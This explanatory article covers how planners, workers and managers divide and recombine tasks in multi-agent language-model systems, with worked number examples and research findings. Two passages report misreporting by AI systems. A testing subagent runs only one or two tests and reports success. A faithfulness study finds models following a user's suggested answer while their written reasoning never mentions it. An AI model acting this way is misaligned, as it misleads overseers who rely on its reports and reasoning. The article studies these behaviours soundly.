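# Planner, worker and manager roles in systems of language-model agents

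## What do the planner, the workers and the manager do?

In a system of language-model agents, several instances of a language model share one task. A language model is a program that produces text in response to text, and an agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, often with tools such as web search or code execution. Many of these systems have three roles. The planner divides the task and writes the instructions, each worker handles one piece, and the manager combines the workers' replies into one answer. A programming tool may use two or three agents, while *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 that the AI company Anthropic set to work on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, meaning one that a computer can check line by line.

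### The second-smallest number

Suppose someone wants the second-smallest number in a list far too long for one reader. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, use this task to show what a planner contributes. A list of twelve numbers is enough to follow the steps by hand:

41, 7, 58, 23, 90, 12, 65, 29, 74, 18, 86, 50

The list begins 7, 12, 18 when sorted from smallest to largest, so the right answer is 12. Three workers each receive four numbers and don't see the others' numbers. Their replies depend on what the planner asks.

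| Worker | Chunk | Reply if asked for the second-smallest number | Reply if asked for the two smallest numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41, 7, 58, 23 | 23 | 7, 23 |
| 2 | 90, 12, 65, 29 | 29 | 12, 29 |
| 3 | 74, 18, 86, 50 | 50 | 18, 50 |

If the planner passes the original question on unchanged, the manager receives 23, 29 and 50. Each worker has answered correctly for its own chunk, but 12 is not among the replies, so no manager can recover it, however capable its model. The 12 is missing because it is the smallest number in its chunk, and worker 2 could not see the 7 in worker 1's chunk. The planner's mistake does not always produce a wrong answer. If 7 and 12 had landed in the same chunk, which happens in 3 out of every 11 random arrangements of these numbers, a manager that took the smallest reply would have been right by luck.

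So the planner has to ask each worker for the two smallest numbers in its chunk, which is a different question from the one it received. The manager then receives 7, 23, 12, 29, 18 and 50, and the second smallest is 12. This works for any list, however it is divided. Only one number in the whole list is smaller than the second smallest, so the second smallest is always among the two smallest in its chunk, and a worker will return it. By the same reasoning, finding the tenth-smallest number requires ten numbers from every worker.

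In the experiments of Xu, Zhu and colleagues, the planner was a language model. It received the original question and a note that the input was too long and would be split into chunks for several workers. It then wrote one prompt for the workers and one for the manager. When the question was to find the second smallest number in a list, the worker prompt asked for the two smallest numbers in ascending order. The manager prompt explained what the workers' replies contained and asked for the second smallest number in the combined set. The planner could write these prompts from the question alone, without the list. The manager did not need the list either. If the list were 128,000 tokens long and each chunk 16,000, eight workers would do all the reading and the manager would see sixteen numbers.

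### Tokens, context and agents

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. Providers charge by the token. A model's context is all the text it has available at one time, and its context window is the most it can hold. Windows have grown quickly. GPT-3.5, a widely used OpenAI model of 2023, could hold 4,096 tokens. Willison (2025) quotes a figure of 200,000 in *Anthropic*, a blog post about that company's research tool, and some models now accept a million.

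An agent fills its context window as it works. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines this process as a loop. At step t the agent has a history hₜ, the record of its task and of its actions and observations so far. The model turns that history into an action, aₜ = π(hₜ), for example a search query. The environment returns an observation, oₜ = E(aₜ), such as a page of search results. The agent adds both to the record, hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, aₜ, oₜ), and the loop repeats. A system with one such loop is a single-agent system, even if the agent uses many tools or reviews its own work. A multi-agent system has several loops, each with its own history, and what one agent learns reaches another only through a message or a shared store. A worker therefore starts with little more than its brief, which consists of the instructions and context it receives for its part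 of the work.

### Two ancestors

The pattern is older than language models. *MapReduce* (Dean and Ghemawat, 2004) describes software that Google used to run large computations on clusters of ordinary computers. A programmer writes two functions, map and reduce. Map turns one piece of the input into key-value pairs, and reduce merges all the values that share a key. The software cuts the input into pieces of 16 to 64 megabytes, and a master program assigns them to idle worker machines. To count the words in a large collection of documents, map outputs the pair (word, 1) for each word, and reduce adds up the ones. To find the second-smallest number in a collection, map returns the two smallest numbers in each piece, and reduce picks the second smallest of the numbers returned.

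The master is less of a planner than its name suggests, because it only schedules. The programmer did the planning by deciding what map should return. MapReduce also guaranteed that if both functions were deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, the divided run would produce exactly what one uninterrupted sequential run would have, even if machines failed along the way. When Dean and Ghemawat killed 200 of 1,746 worker processes in the middle of a sorting job, the system repeated the lost work and the job took 5% longer. Language-model workers come with no such guarantee. Two runs of the same brief can produce different answers, and a wrong answer is harder to detect than a dead machine, because it looks much like a right one, whereas a dead machine stops responding.

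*ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) applied an early form of the three roles to language models. Its Planner writes every step in advance and gives each result a label such as #E1, so that later steps can refer to the result before it exists. Workers fetch the results, and a Solver reads the plan and results and answers. In one test question, the system has to determine whether the Speaker of the US House of Representatives is older than the previous year's Speaker. It must find one name in a supplied document and the other through a web search before it can compare their ages. Most of the Workers are tools, such as an encyclopedia search or a calculator, rather than agents.

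ReWOO was designed to save tokens. In ReAct, then a common method, a model takes one step, waits for the tool's response, and rereads everything so far before taking the next step. With a fixed prompt of F tokens and s new tokens per step, the model reads kF + s·k(k−1)/2 tokens over k steps. ReWOO's Planner and Solver together read at most about 2F + ks. For F = 1,000, s = 200 and k = 5, the total is 7,000 tokens with ReAct and at most about 3,000 with ReWOO.

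The measured savings were about this large or larger. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, ReWOO used 1,986 tokens per question and answered 42.4% correctly, while ReAct used 9,795 tokens and answered 40.8% correctly. Across six public benchmarks, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct. Xu, Peng and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 4.4 percentage points, although the scores they list give an average gain of 2.6. Some of that gain probably reflects GPT-3.5's small context window, since 18 of the 100 failed ReAct runs they inspected had hit the token limit, compared with none of the 100 failed ReWOO runs. In 11 of those ReWOO failures, however, the reasoning and evidence were sound but the final answer was wrong. On a set of trivia questions, a single direct prompt without tools scored 80.6% and ReWOO scored 66.6%, so the more elaborate system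 did not always do better.

### Fixed plans, orchestrators and votes

ReWOO and the number example are both fixed pipelines, since the plan is complete before any worker starts. Such a plan works when the planner can foresee what each step will need. Xu, Peng and colleagues describe a case where it cannot, in which an agent in a simulated household must put a vase in a safe, and the vase could be in any of more than twenty drawers, shelves and cabinets. A planner that cannot look first has to write a step for every place, while an agent that looks as it goes can stop searching once it finds a vase.

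Other systems create workers as needed. In the research tool that Willison discusses, a lead agent plans an investigation and then uses a tool call to start agents that search in parallel. An agent that both plans the work and combines the results is called an orchestrator, and its workers are usually called subagents. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives automated code review as an example. One subagent looks for security flaws, another checks test coverage, others assess style and architecture, and the orchestrator combines their reports into a single review.

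A separate manager has only the planner's prompt and the workers' replies, which is enough to combine a list of numbers. An orchestrator, which both plans the work and combines the results, still has the original request and its reasons for dividing the work as it did, so it can notice a gap and send out another subagent. But its context window must hold every report, and subagents can pass discoveries to each other only through the orchestrator. Anthropic warns that details often disappear after several such handoffs.

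Subagents also differ in how long they last. *How Agents Manage Other Agents* (Schmid, 2026) orders the options by how much control the main agent has over them, from a subagent that works like a single function call to pools of persistent workers and agents that message one another directly. Some experimental evidence supports using subagents like function calls. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperated efficiently when they could treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but had trouble when they had to treat each other as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

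Several agents can also work on the same question without dividing it. In a vote, every agent reads the whole list and the most common answer wins. In a debate, the agents see one another's answers and may revise their own. Both methods add redundancy. If one voter misreads 12 as 72, the others can outvote it, but when the list is divided, only worker 2 sees the 12, and its mistake goes straight to the manager. Voting doesn't help when the list is too long for any single agent to hold. Results for voting are therefore weak evidence about dividing the work, and vice versa. Kim and colleagues note that five agents reach 89% on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, and attribute such gains to votes that correct individual errors. They found quite different behaviour on tasks that require many steps of interaction with an environment.

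### Why designers split work

The simplest reason to divide work among agents is that a model's context window is limited, and a long text can cause errors well before it fills the window. Xu, Zhu and colleagues asked single models to find the kth-smallest or kth-largest number in lists of increasing length. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, was right 67% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 33% of the time at 128,000, the limit of its window. The open model Llama 3.1 70B fell from 63% to 9%. The decline depends on the task. GPT-4o made no errors at any length when it looked up a value by its key. Newer models are much stronger, so these figures are evidence that the effect exists, but not of how large it is now.

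A second context window also keeps clutter out of the first. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) describes long programming sessions in which every file the agent has read and every idea it has abandoned stays in context, which slows responses and increases the cost. A subagent can read the files in its own context window and return a few lines to the main agent.

Running workers at the same time can also save time. The elapsed time is roughly that of one chunk plus the manager's step, if there are enough machines and the replies are short. On the Fermat project, one leader and 999 assistants took 30 hours, while an earlier attempt in September took eleven days (Imperatrice, 2026, *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème*). It is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the number of agents alone. The September team had dozens of agents,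 but it also ran a different model and was producing the first complete formal proof, which the larger team then reproduced.

Splitting the work can also save money, but only when a smaller, cheaper model does most of the reading. The workers together read about as many tokens as one agent would, and their replies and the manager's reading add more. If every role uses the same model, having one agent read the text once costs less. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, explains how to run the subagent that searches a codebase on a lower-cost model. Willison describes a setting from October 2025 in which a stronger model plans and a cheaper one executes.

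Specialisation is another reason to divide work among agents. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* lists specialised instructions, isolated context and parallel work as the purposes of a subagent. An agent with a narrow role can also be given fewer tools, so it has fewer to confuse. Xu, Peng and colleagues examined 20 questions that ReWOO answered correctly with two tools and wrongly with seven. Of the 20 failures, 17 involved a misused tool, such as a search for a celebrity on Yelp, a site for restaurant and business reviews.

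Small pieces of work are easier to check. Anyone can confirm at a glance that 7 and 23 are the two smallest of four numbers, but confirming the answer for a list of 100,000 means reading the list again. Research on factored cognition, which solves problems through small self-contained questions, takes this idea much further. A separate agent can also check work without being attached to earlier choices. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend giving a code change to a reviewer with a fresh context, which sees the change but not the builder's account of it. According to the slides, the new reviewer is no smarter but is useful because it is independent.

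Splitting a task among agents also loses information. A single agent can draw on its full history, but agents in a divided system must compress what they have learned into messages, and some of it is lost, as when worker 2 left the 12 out of its reply. Kim and colleagues call this loss a coordination tax. Xu, Zhu and colleagues distinguish the damage done by the split itself from the workers' errors and from mistakes in combining their results. Whether the gains from splitting exceed the losses depends on the task. With computation held equal, Kim and colleagues measured results ranging from 80.8% better than a single agent's, on financial analysis, to 70.0% worse, on a planning task whose steps depend on one another. Anthropic, whose own products rely on subagents, told developers in October 2026 that using fewer of them can improve quality while reducing cost and delay.

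## How does a planner cut a task into pieces that fit back together?

Before any worker starts, the planner must decide what each one will send back. The manager sees only those replies, so together they must contain everything it needs to compute the answer. To find the second-smallest number in a list, it is enough for each worker to send the two smallest numbers from its part. Other questions need longer replies, and some can't be answered from short replies at all.

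### Sums, averages and medians

Database researchers studied this problem long before language models. *Data Cube* (Gray et al., 1997) sorted functions into three classes by how much information the final step needs about each part of the data. The list 3, 5, 7, 9, 10, 20, 2 can illustrate all three. Suppose the first worker gets 3, 5 and 7, the second gets 9, 10 and 20, and the last gets only the 2.

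| The user wants | Worker 1 has 3, 5, 7 and sends | Worker 2 has 9, 10, 20 and sends | Worker 3 has 2 and sends | The manager | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 39 | 2 | adds the replies | 56 |
| Minimum | 3 | 9 | 2 | takes the smallest | 2 |
| Average | sum 15, count 3 | sum 39, count 3 | sum 2, count 1 | divides 56 by 7 | 8 |
| Median | 3, 5, 7 | 9, 10, 20 | 2 | sorts all seven and takes the fourth | 7 |

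To find a sum or a minimum, each worker answers the user's question for its own chunk, and the manager applies one operation to the results. The database term for such a function is distributive, and the University of Maryland's *Aggregate Function Trichotomy* gives the rule as F(X) = G(F(X₁), F(X₂), …), where F is the function the user wants, X₁ and X₂ are the chunks, and G is the manager's operation. G can differ from F. To count the numbers in the list, each worker counts the numbers in its chunk, and the manager adds the replies 3, 3 and 1 to get 7. If the manager counted the replies instead, it would get 3.

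To compute an average, the manager needs a sum and a count from each worker, which is only two numbers however big the chunk is. If the workers send their own averages instead, 5, 13 and 2, the manager gets about 6.7 rather than 8, because the single 2 in one chunk counts as much as three numbers in another. A planner can easily miss this mistake in testing, since averaging the averages gives the right answer whenever the chunks all hold equally many numbers. Functions that need only a small summary of fixed size from each chunk are called algebraic. The University of Washington's *Measures* puts the N smallest values in this class, so the second-smallest number belongs here too.

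The median, the middle value of a sorted list, is harder. The workers' own medians are 5, 10 and 2, whose median is 5, but the median of the full list is 7. Worker 1 has to send all three of its numbers, because any of them could be the median and it can't see the other chunks. Here the other chunks contain one number smaller than all of worker 1's and three larger, so the median is 7. With two smaller and two larger it would be 5, and with three smaller and one larger it would be 3. The median belongs to a class of functions called holistic, for which no fixed limit on the length of the reply is enough for every list.

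One way around this is to accept an approximate answer, which is what database users mostly do with medians, according to Gray and colleagues. Another is to ask several short questions in a row. Suppose the manager asks how many numbers are at most 8. The workers reply 3, 0 and 1, which makes four of the seven numbers, so the median is at most 8. For 6 the replies are 2, 0 and 1, so the median is above 6. For 7 they are 3, 0 and 1, so the median is 7. Every reply was a single count, but the workers had to go back to their chunks three times. For whole numbers up to a million, about 20 rounds would be enough.

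*Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests a compact way to approximate aggregation over sets, such as counting the different people named in a book. Counts from separate chunks can't simply be added, because the same person can appear in more than one. If one chunk names five people and another names four, the total may be anything from five to nine. An exact count requires a list of the names, which grows with the book. The paper instead uses a 2-kibibyte summary, called a HyperLogLog sketch, kept alongside the language model. A program turns each name into a number that looks random but is always the same for that name, so repeated names don't change the sketch. The sketch has 2,048 slots, each of which keeps only the largest value it has received, and two sketches merge by taking the larger value in every slot. On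 3,969 tasks that combined such aggregation with further reasoning, Gemma 4 31B answered 99.2% correctly with the sketch and 100% with exact aggregation.

Short replies also make corrections difficult. If the user wants the largest number, the workers send 7, 20 and 2, and the manager answers 20. If the 20 turns out to be a typing error, the manager has only 7 and 2 left and would answer 7, although worker 2 also had a 10. *Data Cube* describes the same problem in databases, where updating a maximum takes little computation when a record is added, but deleting a record may force the system to recompute the maximum from the data. A research system has this problem if each worker sends only its best source and one of those sources proves unreliable.

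### From lists to prose

Some questions about text work like these. To find out whether a contract mentions a penalty for late delivery, each worker can answer yes or no for its pages, and one yes is enough. To find the most common complaint in 10,000 customer emails, the manager needs a full tally from each worker, because a complaint that comes second in every batch can still be the most common overall. The workers also have to use the same labels, or the manager will count "overcharged" and "billing error" as two complaints. Song and colleagues handle this with an extractor that maps each relevant record to one standard identity. A planner can do something similar by giving every worker the same fixed list of categories, which also limits the length of the tally.

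The analogy is weaker when the meaning of one piece depends on another. A 7 means the same thing whatever the other chunks contain. But in a detective novel, a remark about a locked window in chapter 2 may matter only because of something in chapter 30, so the worker with chapter 2 has no reason to report it. There is also no formula for who committed the murder, so the planner has to judge what kind of summary will be enough, because nobody can prove it in advance.

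Even so, the planner has some control over how much accuracy a split loses. Xu, Zhu and colleagues measure this loss for a given reply format, such as a token limit. They compare the correct answer with the best that any available manager could do using the best replies the format allows. In the list of seven numbers, a median question loses accuracy if each worker may send one number, but not if each may send three. So a question that seems impossible to split may only need a better reply format, although once the replies are long enough to amount to the whole text, the split has achieved nothing.

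### A planner that writes its own prompts

The planner of Xu, Zhu and colleagues is Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its procedure has three steps.

The planner begins with job assignment, which means choosing how many chunks to make and which worker gets which. In the experiments, the researchers largely fixed this step themselves. They cut every text into chunks of equal length without overlap, so that they could attribute changes in the score to chunk length rather than to where the cuts fell. They also tested a way to choose the length with little computation, by trying each candidate on a handful of documents and keeping the best. For Llama 3.1 70B on a set of open questions about long texts, this method chose chunks of 2,000 tokens when it used three documents, and that length scored 0.55 on the full set. With five documents it chose 16,000 tokens, which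 scored 0.63, the same choice and score as an exhaustive search.

Next, the planner writes the prompts for the workers and the manager. The note that accompanies the user's question is the same for every task. It tells the planner to imagine being the manager, but does not require it to specify the form of the final answer or check that the workers' replies will be enough to produce that answer.

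In the last step, the system runs the prompts on validation cases, which are set-aside examples with known answers. The planner sees which cases the system got wrong and rewrites the prompts. Xu, Zhu and colleagues had the planner revise only once, because repeated revision on the same few examples may produce prompts that work poorly on others.

How much the planner changes the prompts depends on the task. For book summaries, it changed the worker prompt only modestly. The human-written baseline told each worker to read the paragraphs and summarise them, and the planner's version added that the text was an excerpt and asked for key points and themes. The planner's manager prompt mentioned only that each worker had "a different section", omitting the useful explanation in the human-written prompt that the summaries came from sequential parts of the book.

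The planner's prompts scored higher than the human-written ones on number lists and on multiple-choice questions about long documents. Xu, Zhu and colleagues present the difference as a reduction in the manager's errors. But the workers' instructions also differed, since the human-written version had each worker solve its part in isolation. Some of the gain probably came from more useful worker replies, which would have helped any manager.

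### The graduation question

Xu, Zhu and colleagues also print the prompts their planner wrote for a multiple-choice question that should be answered with one letter: "How do users most likely plan to dress for a master's graduation?" The options are (A) a tuxedo or robe, (B) business casual, (C) business attire and (D) whatever clothes they feel comfortable in.

With the number list, the planner changed the workers' question in a way that still let the manager answer the original one. Here it changed the manager's question too. It told each worker to focus on details relevant to "one specific option", without naming the option, and to summarise the findings and the reasons behind them. It told the manager to write a comprehensive overview of the workers' analyses, including popular trends, diversity in preferences and cultural considerations, and to synthesise how users most likely plan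 to dress, "potentially indicating preferences, influences, and recommendations". The planner listed the four options in the manager's prompt but never told the manager to choose between them.

An example shows what the instruction to the workers can do. Suppose the answer depends on how many users mention each kind of clothing, and three workers have these chunks:

| Option | Worker 1's chunk | Worker 2's chunk | Worker 3's chunk | Total |
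|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Tuxedo or robe | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B. Business casual | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C. Business attire | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| D. Comfortable clothes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

If each worker writes about the most prominent option in its chunk, the manager reads one report on robes, one on business casual and one on business attire. None of them mentions the correct answer, D. This question would have been easy to split because its four options are fixed. Each worker needs to send only one count per option, and the manager adds them up. If the answer depended on a few key passages rather than on counts, each worker could report the evidence for every option and write "none" where it found none.

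The manager's instructions caused a separate problem. Even with perfect counts, a manager that writes an overview of trends may never choose a letter, and a grader that expects one would mark the answer wrong. A round of validation would probably catch this quickly. The missing evidence for D is harder to notice, because the final answer would look reasonable and the reports would support it.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues print these prompts as an illustration and give no result for this question. The planner's prompts did better than the human-written ones on the multiple-choice set as a whole, despite any flaws like this one. A planner could still catch many of these flaws before any worker starts by writing down what ideal replies to the worker prompt would look like, then trying to answer the user's original question from those replies alone.

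### When the planning happens

A planner that writes the whole plan in advance can start all the workers at once, and the cost is easy to predict. This suits a list of numbers, where nothing one worker finds changes what another should do. It fails when the plan depends on facts that emerge only during the work, as with the vase that could have been in any of twenty places. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes research this way, with people following leads as they find them, and concludes that a fixed, one-pass pipeline can't do it.

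The company's Research tool therefore plans as it goes. A lead agent works out an approach and saves its plan to external memory, because the system cuts off its context beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan might be lost. It then starts subagents, reads what they return, and decides whether to stop, change its strategy or start more. Once it has enough information, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

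*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version. Its orchestrator can only delegate one subtask or finish with an answer, and it gets at most ten attempts. It never searches or runs code itself. In one test question, it had to find a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art named after that year's Chinese zodiac animal, and count how many figures in a set of twelve zodiac animals had a visible hand.

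In its first brief, the orchestrator supplied catalogue numbers from the model's own memory, but they belonged to unrelated drawings. It also suggested that the figures were probably Tang dynasty ceramics, when they were jade from the Qing dynasty, about a thousand years later. A fixed plan would have kept both mistakes. In the second brief, the orchestrator told the worker to avoid those catalogue numbers. The fifth worker ran out of time, but it had found that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves, and the orchestrator included this in the sixth brief. By the seventh attempt, the orchestrator's tentative answer was 11. It had workers check the other figures and gave 11, the correct answer, on the tenth attempt.

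Adaptive planning takes time and money. The zodiac question cost $3.06, against an average of $0.79 per question with the same model. The system answered 34 of the test's 165 questions correctly after more than five attempts. Late attempts can therefore rescue a poor start, but they have to run one after another. An adaptive planner also has to stop at the right time. Anthropic's early agents kept searching the web for sources that did not exist. Supervision adds overhead too. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes a developer who ran four subagents at once and looked for the overhead in duplicated reading, but was more surprised by the orchestrator's own suggestion to check on the others.

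In recursive planning, a worker whose piece is still too large becomes a planner and splits it again, so no single manager has to read hundreds of replies. But the number of agents grows quickly. If every agent above the bottom level starts five others, a five-level hierarchy contains 781 agents.

Each level also adds another chance to lose information. According to rickhigh's *Claude Code and Agent SDK Subagents*, a subagent in Claude Code normally starts without its parent's conversation, so each parent has to pass on whatever its subagents need. If each handoff preserved a particular requirement 95% of the time, it would survive the four handoffs to the bottom of a five-level hierarchy about 81% of the time. Developers can stop a subagent from splitting its task further by withholding the tool that starts subagents.

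Replies can also lose information as they move up the hierarchy. Suppose a middle manager combines the results from the first two workers on the list of seven numbers. It should send up a sum of 54 and a count of 6. If it sends only the average, 9, the top manager has just 9 and 2, and may average them to get 5.5 instead of the correct 8. The reply format has to work at every level, including those where an agent may treat its reply as the final answer.

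### What goes into a brief

Anthropic's lead agent originally gave its subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that every subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

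Specifying an output format lets the lead agent combine the results, as asking for a sum and a count did in the list example. If one subagent reports chip shortages by year and another reports them by manufacturer, the lead agent can't match them up, however good each report is. Boundaries specify what a worker should leave to others. Workers also need guidance on sources. Human testers noticed that early versions of the agents chose websites written to rank high in search results over academic papers and other authoritative sources that ranked lower. Adding advice on source quality to the prompts helped correct this.

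A sample brief in lecture slides from UT Austin shows how specific these fields can be. The objective is to find out why a PDF of a schedule is out of date. The worker must return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix. It may search and read files in two folders, but it may not edit anything or redesign the build system. It stops after finding one cause that a test could disprove, or after 12 minutes. The stopping rule is easy to forget, but it prevents the kind of endless search that Anthropic describes.

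A planner also has to decide how much background to include. Ruan and colleagues compared three approaches on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require web search and other tools. Workers received only their instruction, or also the orchestrator's entire history, or also the parts of that history the orchestrator considered relevant. The reported scores are 86%, 84% and 96%, but the results listed by difficulty add up to 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, or 84%, 84% and 92%. Selected context scored highest either way, but a lead of four or five questions out of 50 is only suggestive. They explain that too little background left out clues from earlier steps, while the full history made the useful parts hard to find. Their prompt template for these workers also included the user's original question, a simple protection against the sort of drift in the graduation example.

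Anthropic's lead agent also had trouble judging how many workers a question needed, and early versions sometimes started 50 for a simple one. The company put explicit rules in its prompt:

| Question | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| Direct comparison | 2 to 4 subagents | 10 to 15 each |
| Complex research | more than 10 subagents, with clearly divided responsibilities | no number given |

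Under these rules, a comparison may take 20 to 60 tool calls, several times as many as looking up a simple fact. The numbers are for one product and the models of mid-2025, and Anthropic does not report how much each rule or part of the brief contributed. It also warns that small changes to the lead agent can change the subagents' behaviour unpredictably, so a planner's prompt needs testing with the whole system running.

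### Dividing by type of work or by context

A good brief can't fully make up for a badly divided task. Developers often divide a software project by the job titles of a human team, with one agent to write the code, another to test it and a third to review it. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, later guidance for developers, advises against this in most cases. The tester doesn't know why the first agent made its choices, and the reviewer doesn't know which alternatives it tried and rejected. Each handoff loses some of this context. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

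Anthropic recommends dividing a task by context, so that work needing the same information stays with one agent. The agent that builds a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes how the feature works. If a project has four features that each need code, tests and documentation, assigning one agent to each type of work creates two handoffs per feature, or eight in all. Assigning one agent to each feature avoids handoffs until the four features have to work together.

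Some tasks have natural boundaries, so one agent can study market trends in Asia while another studies Europe. Separate agents can build the visible part of a website and the server behind it if the planner first fixes the interface, meaning the exact requests and responses that the two parts will exchange. Slides from UT Austin list cuts that go wrong because nobody has made such a decision, such as two tasks that each have to settle the same data model, or a task whose input another agent has yet to design.

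The amount of information that has to pass between agents seems to be a better guide to dividing a task than the type of work each agent does. The code review system described earlier appears to conflict with the guidance because it divides work by type, with one subagent looking for security flaws and another checking test coverage, and Anthropic recommends that division elsewhere. But each reviewer can read the same finished code and report without waiting for the others, so very little has to pass between them. The guidance makes a similar exception for an agent that only runs tests against stated requirements, since it doesn't need to know how the code was written.

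In the guidance's customer support example, that amount is small. A customer writes that an order isn't working. The order's history is more than 2,000 tokens long and mostly irrelevant to the fault, so a subagent reads it and returns 50 to 100 tokens with the order's status and purchase date. Anthropic recommends this kind of split when the material is long, most of it is irrelevant, and the planner can say exactly what to extract. The last condition is the hardest to meet. If the fault came from an incompatible accessory in the same order, the status and date would be correct, but the support agent would still lack the fact it needed.

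## What makes a sub-question checkable, and how much does checking help?

A clear brief reduces workers' mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. A manager that receives the number 23 can't tell from the number alone whether the worker misread its chunk. Whether anyone can check the answer without too much work depends on what the planner asked.

An answer is easy to check if checking it takes less work than producing it. It is locally checkable if a judge (a person, a program or another agent) can assess it from the worker's piece alone. The answer to a sub-question can have both properties, one or neither.

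| Sub-question | Answer | Cheap to check? | Locally checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to 8,051? | 83 and 97 | Yes, with one multiplication | Yes |
| How many of the 400 emails in this batch complain about delivery? | 37 | No, the judge has to read all 400 again | Yes |
| Which clause of the contract contradicts clause 4? | Clause 31 | Yes, the judge reads two clauses instead of the whole contract | No, clause 31 is in another worker's pages |
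| Which detail in chapter 2 matters most to the plot? | The locked window | No, the judge has to read the book | No, it depends on later chapters |

The effort of checking can also depend on the answer. If a worker reports that a contract has a penalty for late delivery on page 12, the judge only has to read that page, but if the worker reports no such penalty, the judge has to read everything the worker read. A planner can make some answers easier to check by asking for evidence. For example, a worker that counts complaints can also list the 37 emails it counted, and the judge can open ten of them to see whether they are complaints. To find complaints that the worker missed, the judge also has to sample from the other 363.

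Formal mathematics has many pieces with both properties. In Lean, a language for formal proofs, a larger proof can use smaller results called lemmas. A program can check a lemma from its proof and the statements that proof relies on. This suits large teams like the 1,000 agents that Martin describes, because one agent can use another's lemma without reading its proof.

Software tests also take little effort to run, but they cover only the cases someone thought to test. When a separate subagent runs them, the most serious failure Anthropic describes is that it runs only one or two and reports success when they pass. Anthropic's remedy is a brief that requires the subagent to run the full set of tests, including inputs that should fail.

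### Judges who see one step

The idea of checking work in small pieces predates today's agents. Researchers working on factored cognition study whether people or models can solve a hard problem when each sees only a small part of it. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with human judges and reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert.

An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, from subclaims and supporting quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Participants who had not read the review each judged single steps. They judged either whether the quotations supported a subclaim or whether the main claim followed, assuming all the subclaims were true. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

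With subclaims, the method accepted only 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, so 91% of the accepted claims were true. Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. The 91% is probably too high, because Ought chose the passing threshold after seeing the results, and with other reasonable thresholds only 60% of the accepted claims were true. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps, and the experiment involved short reviews and very small arguments. It is therefore modest evidence that people can catch some bad arguments by checking one step at a time.

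### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI used local checks to train a model. A person needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, so human judgments of whole summaries were very expensive to collect. The researchers split each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. At each level, people compared a summary only with the text the model had just received. One such task took less than a fiftieth of the time needed for a whole book.

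These checks were local and took little effort, but above the bottom level they compared a summary with other summaries rather than with the book. If a summary of chapter 3 contained a mistake, a summary of chapters 1 to 10 could repeat it and still pass. Whole-book summaries received much lower ratings than the individual steps, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from level to level. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and its average score was well below that of human-written summaries.

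Some mistakes were hard to detect even at the bottom level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The model saw only that passage and described the request as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it is an invitation to dance. A judge who saw only the same passage could easily have approved the summary. Wu and colleagues suggest that judges could have consulted the original text when the summaries were confusing. That would have caught more errors but made the checks slower and less local.

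### Does separate work make reasoning easier to check?

Checking a model's steps is useful only if those steps determine its answer. A model can reach an answer for one reason and write down another. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether dividing a question into sub-questions reduces this problem, comparing three methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions with an early Claude model.

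| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after an error in the reasoning | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions answered in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions answered in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

For the third column, the researchers had a model insert a mistake into one step and continue the reasoning from there. With ordinary reasoning, the final answer rarely changed, which suggests that the written steps often had little influence on it. For the last column, the user's message included a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the correct answer is (B)". The reasoning never mentioned this suggestion, even when the model followed it.

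Separate contexts reduced the influence of suggested answers because a worker that receives only "When was this band formed?" never sees the user's suggestion. When the model answered all the sub-questions in one context, it became more suggestible. Separate contexts also lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with ordinary reasoning, partly because the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question.

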